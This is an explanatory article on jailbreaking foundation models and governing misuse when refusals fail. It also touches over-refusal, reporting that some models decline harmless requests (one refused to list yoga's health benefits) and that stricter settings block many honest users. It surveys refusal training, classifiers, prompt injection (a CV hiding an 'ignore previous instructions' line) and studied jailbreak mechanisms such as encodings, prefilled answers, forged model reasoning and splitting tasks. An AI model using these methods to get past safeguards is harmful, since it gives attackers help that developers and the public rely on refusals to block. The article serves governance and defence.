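# Jailbreaking of foundation models, and how to govern misuse when refusals fail

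## What refusals, jailbreaks and misuse are

Jailbreaking means prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The targeted systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, but since late 2022 users and researchers have kept finding ways to get an answer anyway.

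How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, covers harms including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual abuse imagery. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

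### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a foundation model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network, a program made of many connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights or parameters, whenever the output is wrong. A language model learns in this way to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text on almost any subject in its training data, including harmful ones.

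Post-training then shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples, some of which pair an irresponsible request with the reply they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's answers, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, describes these two methods as the main way companies reduced harmful outputs. Many developers now add adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that worked and train the model to handle them properly.

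A refusal is a response, trained through this process, in which the model declines a request that its developer considers harmful. The model learns to refuse from examples, not from a rule written into the program, and it can fail to refuse requests that don't resemble those examples. Clifford points out that fine-tuning also leads models to refuse some benign requests.

Refusal training also leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Developers can try to remove it by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a specific capability. Filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and current unlearning methods are often not robust, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

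### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Some safeguards, such as refusal training, data filtering and unlearning, change the model's weights. Others are part of the larger system around the model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

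The most important safeguard of this outer kind is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels requests or outputs as safe or harmful. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses classifiers to look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

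Monitoring covers a user's activity across many requests. If a user keeps sending prompts that the filters block, the provider can warn them, restrict their access or close their account. Access rules determine who can use a capability, for instance by requiring identity checks. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group of cyber defenders. According to Nachez in *Same model, different safeguards*, both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the classifiers lifted. The same weights can therefore carry quite different risks depending on the safeguards around them, which the developer can change without retraining the model.

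Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm can still be prevented when one fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection alone. The comparison holds only to the extent that the safeguards fail independently. If the same rewording of a request gets past both the model's refusals and a classifier, the two together protect little better than one.

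### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A typical jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in extra text that leads the model to answer it. The best-known early example was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a role-play prompt that users pasted in front of their questions to ChatGPT. It worked for almost any question, including those about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content. A jailbreak that works across many harmful requests, as DAN did, is called universal, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few behaviours.

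Organisations define "universal jailbreak" differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it as a jailbreak that works across many requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5, applied the term to a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", all within a single domain. A technique that opened up all of cybersecurity but nothing in biology would be universal by Anthropic's definition but might not be by a stricter one. When a company announces that testers found no universal jailbreak, its definition is worth checking.

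A jailbreak's breadth alone is also a poor guide to its danger. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour. A narrow jailbreak that unblocks a single very dangerous capability could do more harm than a broad one that gives access only to information already available in a library.

Developers authorize much of the search for jailbreaks. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Companies employ their own red teams and also invite outside ones. A researcher who finds a flaw independently can follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately, allowing a limited time to fix it, and then publishing.

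### Prompt injection is a different attack

The adversary in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is usually a third party who plants instructions in content that the model will read for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack deceives the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong. Security specialists call this form indirect prompt injection because the attacker does not interact with the AI system directly.

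The attack works because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The model receives everything in the prompt as one run of text and predicts the next token from it. Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers largely fixed by making the database treat user input only as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix.

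Refusal training does little for the recruiter, because approving a CV is not a dangerous request. Limiting what the system can do while it reads text from strangers helps more. One rule of thumb in the article is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. That rule offers little protection against a jailbreak in a chat window, because the harmful answer goes straight to the person who asked for it.

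People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the first term, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) that people kept using one name for the other. Two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, still file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as the security company Pillar Security observes. This grouping has some logic, since both attacks rely on crafted input and a planted instruction can itself contain a jailbreak. But a buyer cannot tell from the label "prompt injection protection" which of the two problems a product addresses.

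### Misuse, uplift and dual use

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It only partly overlaps with jailbreaking, since a red-teamer can jailbreak a model without harming anyone, and a fraudster can get a polite business letter without a jailbreak. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Both depend on many things besides the model, including the attacker's motives and resources. Someone who wants to build a weapon also needs materials and equipment, and controls on those may matter more than what a chatbot will explain.

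Uplift is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools; some writers call it capability gain. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) offers a formula for one version of it, in which the other tool is a weaker model that the attacker can question directly:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of malicious tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the strong model accurately completes when someone attacks it, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when someone simply asks. Suppose that a jailbroken strong model completes 65 of 100 easy tasks and the weak model completes 60, so the uplift is five percentage points. On 100 hard tasks the figures might be 40 and 5, an uplift of 35 points. The attacker gains far more from the jailbreak on the hard tasks, even though it succeeds less often. Significant uplift therefore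 requires tasks that the weaker model cannot manage.

A comparison can overstate what a strong model adds if its baseline leaves out the attacker's other resources, which include search engines, textbooks, weaker models and perhaps knowledgeable friends. An uplift study can get closer to real conditions by having people attempt a task with an AI assistant. For example, novices might troubleshoot a harmless laboratory procedure.

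Dual use describes a capability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a hospital's network administrator might ask a model how to tell whether a web server is running software with a known security flaw, in order to install the missing update. An intruder who wants the hospital's records could ask exactly the same question. The correct answer is the same for both, and nothing in the text shows which of them is asking. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic made the same point about Fable 5, saying that the ability to find weaknesses in a program is useful both to experts who repair them and to attackers who exploit them.

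A classifier that receives only the question has to treat both people alike. If it blocks the administrator's request, that is a false positive, which means that a safeguard has stopped a harmless request. Developers sometimes accept such errors on purpose by setting a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the system blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and said that the older model took over in under 5 per cent of sessions, including both justified and mistaken interventions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the similar phrase "margin of safety" differently, to mean the allowance that a developer makes for error in its own risk measurements.

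### Closed and open-weight release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can run classifiers, watch for abuse and withdraw access. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which slightly reduces that control.

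An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The term is broader than "open source", because many developers publish the weights under a restrictive licence and keep the training data and code private. Open weights let researchers examine a model closely, small organisations adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

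Open-weight models also give whoever downloads them control over the safeguards. Clifford reports that users could often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and that researchers in one study reversed the safety fine-tuning of various models in Meta's open-weight Llama family for under $200. Someone who can retrain the model doesn't need a clever prompt. The developer also can't recall the model once people have saved copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones at the end of 2025.

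### From role-play prompts to layered defences

The first jailbreaks to attract wide attention were role-play prompts such as DAN, which spread soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after six months of safety work that cut rule-breaking responses by 82 per cent, but Clifford recounts that users jailbroke it within 24 hours. Developers then added classifiers, red teams and payments to outsiders who reported flaws, and gave government testers in Britain and the United States access before release. These measures had improved defences by January 2026. CNAS cites an Anthropic defence in which more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak, though testers still found narrow ones. But in February the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that refines an attack using only the model's replies, and in April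 its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Fable 5 followed in June with layered classifiers, but a reported jailbreak soon led to US export controls and a suspension that lasted until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Governance architecture

Anthropic suspects that no model provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. A company in that position needs both good safeguards and a decision, made in advance, about how it will act when they fail.

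To govern misuse, developers usually rely in part on a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and decisions. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A typical clause commits the company to stronger security and monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a weapon of mass destruction.

A governance architecture is the wider set of roles, limits, evidence, deadlines, powers and outside checks that an organisation uses to manage a risk and make such a policy work. Suppose a researcher writes to a company on a Friday evening to report a jailbreak that makes its model produce working attack code. A named person is responsible for reading the message. A written limit already rules out this kind of help, so nobody has to debate it over the weekend. Engineers have a fixed number of hours to reproduce the attack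 and record what it unlocks. If they confirm the report, a designated person can switch the feature off without the sales department's agreement. Someone outside the company can later examine the records to check whether all of this happened.

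## How jailbreaks get past refusals, and why fixes do not end them

What a developer needs to repair after a jailbreak depends on why the refusal failed. Research since 2023 points to five causes, and a single attack often exploits several. These explanations are not settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two oldest explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

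### Helpfulness competes with refusal

Pre-training rewards a chat model for likely continuations of text, while post-training rewards it for following instructions and for refusing dangerous ones. An attacker can word a request so that a refusal would go against what the rest of the training rewarded. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem "competing objectives".

The three researchers tested the idea on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, models that are now several generations old. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the companies' safety training could already have covered them. They tried 30 attack methods and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 3 per cent of the plain requests. Telling it to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase raised that to 22 per cent, compared with 6 per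 cent for a neutral greeting. With style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 complied with 25 per cent of the requests, and with those rules reversed it complied with none.

With 32 requests, those percentages stand for one, seven, two and eight answers. The difference between seven and two is only suggestive, but the difference between eight and none is good evidence that the particular instruction mattered, not just the prompt's length or oddity. Wei and colleagues argue that the model writes the enthusiastic opening because the instruction to do so is harmless in itself, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the opening, they argue, a refusal is unlikely because text that begins that way rarely turns into one.

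More data or a larger model would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the training objective. The method used to train GPT-4 includes terms that keep the model close to its pre-trained version even during safety training. The researchers suggest that developers may have to build human values into pre-training, which they could hardly do in response to a bug report.

### Refusal training covers less ground than the model's abilities

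Pre-training exposes a model to far more kinds of text than safety training does. An attacker can therefore put a dangerous request in a form that the model can process but that safety training did not cover, such as a cipher, an unusual output format or another language. Wei and colleagues named this "mismatched generalization".

One clear example used a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34 per cent of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 with 38 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3 per cent, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoding, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 was less safe here than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could understand more of the encoded requests.

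Claude v1.3 also shows that a patch against one kind of attack can leave a model open to others. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. It even refused a harmless control question in the same role-play form. Yet at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests, on both Claude and GPT-4. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96 per cent of these requests for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude.

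The most successful attacks combined simple ones, and there are far more possible combinations than a developer can train against individually. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists one at a time, and reports that the results support the 2023 explanation.

The obvious fix is to extend safety training to more kinds of input, and keep extending it as the model gains abilities. Wei and colleagues also argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode a message won't detect a harmful request in it, which matters for the external classifiers that many developers now use.

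### A refusal can rest on a few words or one internal direction

Even where training has covered a request, the refusal may be shallow, meaning that it depends largely on the first few words of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. It began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with a short apology and refusal. This cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, reproducing most of the visible effect of safety training.

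A simple formula explains why this is fragile. Let x be a harmful request, h a complete harmful answer and h₁ the first token of that answer. The probability that the model gives the whole answer is:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to begin one. If an attacker then gets the model past the first token, it may be as likely to continue with the harmful answer as a model with no safety training.

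The researchers tested this by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some developers' interfaces also allow it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases after five supplied tokens and 57.0 per cent after forty. Ordinary training rarely prepares a model for this situation, because people who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. And a model that always refuses at once in training is never penalised for what it would have written later.

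Qi and colleagues therefore made 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. They trained the model further on these "safety recovery" examples, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The attack success rate with five supplied tokens fell to 2.8 per cent, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The training helped less against an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. That attack's success rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent.

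Later work has extended this approach. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, in each of three models. The suppression was still present 20 to 100 tokens into the answer, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when read at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A system could insert such a marker partway through an answer and check for those signs again.

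Refusal may depend on more than the first few words of a response. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied small open models whose refusals had failed after a forced opening, and restored an internal signal of harm at different points in the response. Restoring it throughout the first half brought refusals back to 42 per cent, about as much as restoring it everywhere. Restoring it only at the very start brought them back to 9 per cent, and restoring it in the second half brought them back to 6 per cent, even at double strength.

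Other researchers have looked inside models for what causes refusals. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the points for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction in the space. Erasing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga could be dangerous.

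That edit requires access to the model's internals, which users of a closed chat service don't have. But Arditi and colleagues also found that adding optimised strings of characters to an ordinary prompt suppresses the same direction.

Later work has complicated this picture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, from hate speech to missing information, and found clearly different directions for them. Zhao and colleagues, as described in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that this happened in 90 per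 cent of successful jailbreaks.

Kumar and Ahuja also argue that no single explanation covers every jailbreak. For individual attacks that had worked, they searched for the smallest set of changes inside the model that would restore the refusal. On a Llama model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods routinely failed even after 20. In one case, a role-play prompt had obtained instructions for acquiring firearms illegally. The refusal returned when they strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. They mostly count a refusal as restored when the first token of the answer matches that of the original refusal, which is a weak test because refusals can be shallow.

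If models often detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway, teaching them to detect more kinds of harm will fix only some failures. Developers could also make models refuse more reliably when they detect harm, or monitor the internal signal of harm directly.

### Models do not reliably tell whose instructions they are reading

A language model receives everything as one run of text, so developers insert markers, hidden from the user, to show which parts come from the developer, the user, an outside document or the model's own earlier reasoning. These sources are supposed to carry different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use the markers to tell the sources apart.

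The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal state. Since the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. It classified text that the model had written as private reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. The figure was 83 per cent with all the markers removed, and 85 per cent when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The result depended on the style of the text, and the markers made almost no difference.

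An attacker can exploit this by adding text to a harmful request that imitates the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4 per cent of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The imitation succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on three of the models and between 17 and 52 per cent on the other three, all GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent when the researchers kept the argument and changed the style.

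The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV exploits the same weakness, because a model may give a command the user's authority if it sounds like the user. Developers can train models to spot known imitations. But a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own has to discount both, and one that treats every request to upload a file as suspect will also refuse legitimate requests. Ye and colleagues conclude that a lasting fix requires models that represent the source of a text separately from its style. How to train such models remains an open question.

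### A harmful task can be split into parts that look harmless

An attacker can also avoid making any request that the model should refuse. Many harmful projects consist mostly of ordinary steps, so the attacker can ask for each step separately and combine the results.

A disputed example comes from a single episode involving Claude Fable 5, not a controlled experiment. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown a report on the alleged jailbreak. According to Moussouris, researchers gave the model code containing both known flaws and flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders do the same work every day. However, a script that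 confirms a flaw is gone can also show whether it remains in someone else's system.

Wei and colleagues had tested a similar attack on a smaller scale, splitting sensitive phrases within one prompt into pieces for the model to reassemble. It worked on 34 per cent of requests to GPT-4 and 59 per cent of those to Claude v1.3. The model still received the whole request and could in principle have refused it. If an attacker spreads the parts over separate conversations, or over models from different companies, no model receives all the parts together.

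More refusal training can't stop a user from splitting a harmful request into harmless parts, because each part on its own deserves an answer. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model may not be enough either. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, warn that a model might reconstruct a dangerous capability from the harmless facts and reasoning skills that remain. They consider controls on the surrounding system best suited to this problem. Such controls can assess a user's requests together, but they don't cover requests the user sends to another provider.

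### Why a low failure rate is not a low risk

Suppose that a developer has reduced all these failures until only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past a model's refusals, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000). With 5,000 attempts it is over 99 per cent. To keep the chance to 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000. Software can send thousands of prompts cheaply. The chance that somebody succeeds is also the same whether one person makes 5,000 attempts or 5,000 people make one each.

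A single successful jailbreak may also give an attacker most of a strong model's abilities. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks to measure the "jailbreak tax", the drop in answer quality that some defenders had hoped would accompany any jailbreak elaborate enough to work. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, lost 33.1 per cent of its performance on average, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. Zhu and colleagues advise developers of leading models not to rely on the jailbreak tax in their safety arguments.

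Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can make an estimate too high or too low. If a model's sampling has no randomness, sending it the same prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. Attempts can also share a hidden cause of failure. Suppose one dangerous request in ten succeeds once in 100 tries and the other nine never succeed. The average is still one in 1,000, but somebody who makes 1,000 attempts at a single randomly chosen request has only about a 10 per cent chance of success, rather than 63 per cent. Success rates do differ widely in practice. When Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by how strongly the forged text registered as the model's own reasoning, success ranged from 9 per cent in the lowest group to 90 per cent in the highest.

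The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn. Someone who sees which wording nearly worked will improve the next attempt, and automated methods do this systematically. Once a technique works, others can copy it, and their chance of success is then far higher than one in 1,000. A provider can close accounts that keep triggering refusals, which limits the number of attempts, n, but not the chance that each one succeeds, p. The 63 per cent is therefore not a forecast for any particular model. To judge risk from a published failure rate, one also needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make and what the attacker learns from each.

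### Why patching continues

Repeated attempts matter because developers cannot patch every weakness. According to CNAS, this is because a model that learns from examples only approximates the boundary between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. Better examples improve the approximation, but no model generalises perfectly. A patch usually adds examples close to one known attack and leaves mistakes elsewhere uncorrected. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that even adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack that developers used in it.

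Models can be inconsistent about what they refuse, even when requests are harmless. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups with the same meaning but different wording. They found that some models accepted one version and refused a close paraphrase. They did not test harmful requests, but if models refuse those just as inconsistently, attackers could get past some refusals by rewording the request, which is the easiest thing to try next.

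A developer can respond by making the model refuse more across the board. This mostly affects honest users, because they are far more numerous. In an invented case of one million requests, 100 are harmful. A lenient setting refuses 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, so it stops 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting refuses 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so it stops nine more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones.

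Experiments on models' internals show a similar trade-off. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. Models refused more of the harmful requests and also more of the harmless ones.

The trade-off is less severe when a model separates safe from unsafe requests well, and that separation can be improved. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and found that the internal direction for answering a request lay almost at right angles to the direction for judging it safe. Making such a model more or less willing to answer affects safe and unsafe requests alike. The researchers changed the weights so that willingness depended on the safety judgement, to reduce both jailbreaks and mistaken refusals. Their method scored 11.45 per cent higher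 than the best competing one on F1, a combined measure of accuracy, and the models kept about 96 per cent of their performance on ordinary tasks. This is encouraging, but the models are small, and the method helps only when the safety judgement is right. For a dual-use request, the right judgement may depend on who is asking.

### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues think the field has expected too much of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, because a question that is suitable in a classroom may be unacceptable elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by inventing a suitable context. The researchers therefore propose "capability control" as a separate goal, with hard limits on what a model can do for anyone in any context, even under attack. For example, a model would be unable to give detailed guidance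 on making a human pathogen more lethal.

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and most refusal training only suppresses it. Some forms of data filtering and unlearning aim at removal, though traces of the capability can survive and later re-emerge. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want defence in depth across the training data, the weights and the deployed system. Existing tests often can't show whether a capability is gone or just didn't appear during testing.

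Supporters of alignment might say that a perfectly aligned model would need no further limits. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that a judgement that depends on context can always be manipulated through context, so high-stakes cases need a backstop. Others doubt that anyone can remove dangerous knowledge without damaging general ability, because the two are so entangled. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult but argue that making a capability harder to extract already stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

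That second reply seems right, but it makes the "hard limit" less strict than the definition suggests. The proposal works better for some dangers than others. Few people need instructions for a deadlier pathogen, so a developer can block them without making the product much less useful, although the underlying virology also serves vaccine research. Cybersecurity is harder, and Moussouris argues that Anthropic could not remove the ability at issue in the Fable 5 case without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A developer who sets a hard limit there must either draw it narrowly and leave much of the risk, or accept a less useful product.

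### The objection that robustness has improved

Models have nonetheless become much harder to jailbreak. In 2023 a single combined attack succeeded on 94 per cent of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4. Before trying their new attack, Ye and colleagues found that the six models they tested resisted at least 96 per cent of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The two studies used different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the change is too large to dismiss. CNAS calls all models fundamentally vulnerable in principle, but says that developers can harden them enough in practice to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

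Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this would put the success rate below about one in 66,000 with 95 per cent confidence, but they were not, because human testers learn as they go. A February method from the UK's AI Security Institute then showed how quickly such a figure can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues report that it evaded deployed classifiers almost perfectly, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's answers. When the institute tested Fable 5, it developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

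The institute's testers are specialists with time and good tools, and few attackers can match them. Better defences have therefore probably reduced the number of people who can get dangerous help from a leading model. This safety gain lasts only until someone publishes or sells a method that less skilled people can use.

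## The difference between a known issue and a governed risk

A known issue is a flaw that an organisation acknowledges and fixes case by case. Jailbreaking fits this description because developers admit that people can jailbreak their models, and they fix many of the jailbreaks they learn about. A risk is governed when the organisation has also decided in advance who is accountable for it, how much of it is acceptable and what will happen if it exceeds that limit.

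A public notice from April 2025 illustrates the gap between a known issue and a governed risk. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned and later publishes them. Its note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on services from many vendors, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The center considered them "of low severity on their own" but thought that such a widespread weakness raised the risk. It notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so most had 50 days' warning before publication and X had 17.

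The note credits the two people who reported the jailbreaks and says that various vendors had changed their services in response. It gives no repair dates or before-and-after test results, and it includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw. The other companies may have handled the reports well, but an outsider can't tell.

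### Seven conditions

Seven conditions make a workable test of whether an organisation governs a risk or merely knows about it. They are not an official standard, but each has a counterpart in the much older practice of managing flaws in ordinary software.

| Condition | For jailbreaks | In software vulnerability management |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One identifiable person answers for the risk | Each system has an owner who must arrange its repairs |
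| Written limit | A statement, made beforehand, of what help the model must not give and how much failure is tolerable | A policy on which flaws may stay open, and on which systems |
| Measurement against the limit | Tests that count failures in the units the limit uses | Scans that compare installed software with lists of known flaws |
| Deadline for fixing | A set time to contain a confirmed jailbreak, shorter for worse ones | Repair periods that depend on risk |
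| Power to restrict the product | Someone can switch off a feature or withdraw the model | Someone can disconnect a system that has no patch |
| Outside check | People independent of the product team test the safeguards and read the records | Auditors, independent researchers and coordinators such as CERT |
| Records that change later decisions | Past failures alter the next limit, test or release | Logs of flaws and of exceptions, which expire unless someone renews them |

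A recent US government order combines several of these. On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to revise their vulnerability policies and fix flaws on timelines that depend on risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). According to 陳 (2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, iThome), agencies must consider whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or full control. The answers determine whether the agency has 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade to fix the flaw.

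For the most dangerous flaws, the agency has three calendar days to install a patch, disable what is affected or take it off the internet. If no patch exists, it must still do one of the other two. An outside body sets the deadline. In late October, for example, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used for many websites, that attackers were already exploiting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

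CISA (2026) describes the directive as a shift from ranking flaws by severity scores alone towards using evidence of exploitation and exposure. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Fixing a clever jailbreak that only researchers have used, on a model with little dangerous ability, can wait longer than fixing a crude one that criminals are already sharing.

The comparison with software is weakest for repairs. A scanner can confirm that a computer runs the corrected version of a program, but nobody can confirm that a jailbreak has stopped working in every rewording. A deadline for a jailbreak should therefore cover containment, such as blocking the known versions or restricting the feature they unlock. Deeper repairs can have a later deadline.

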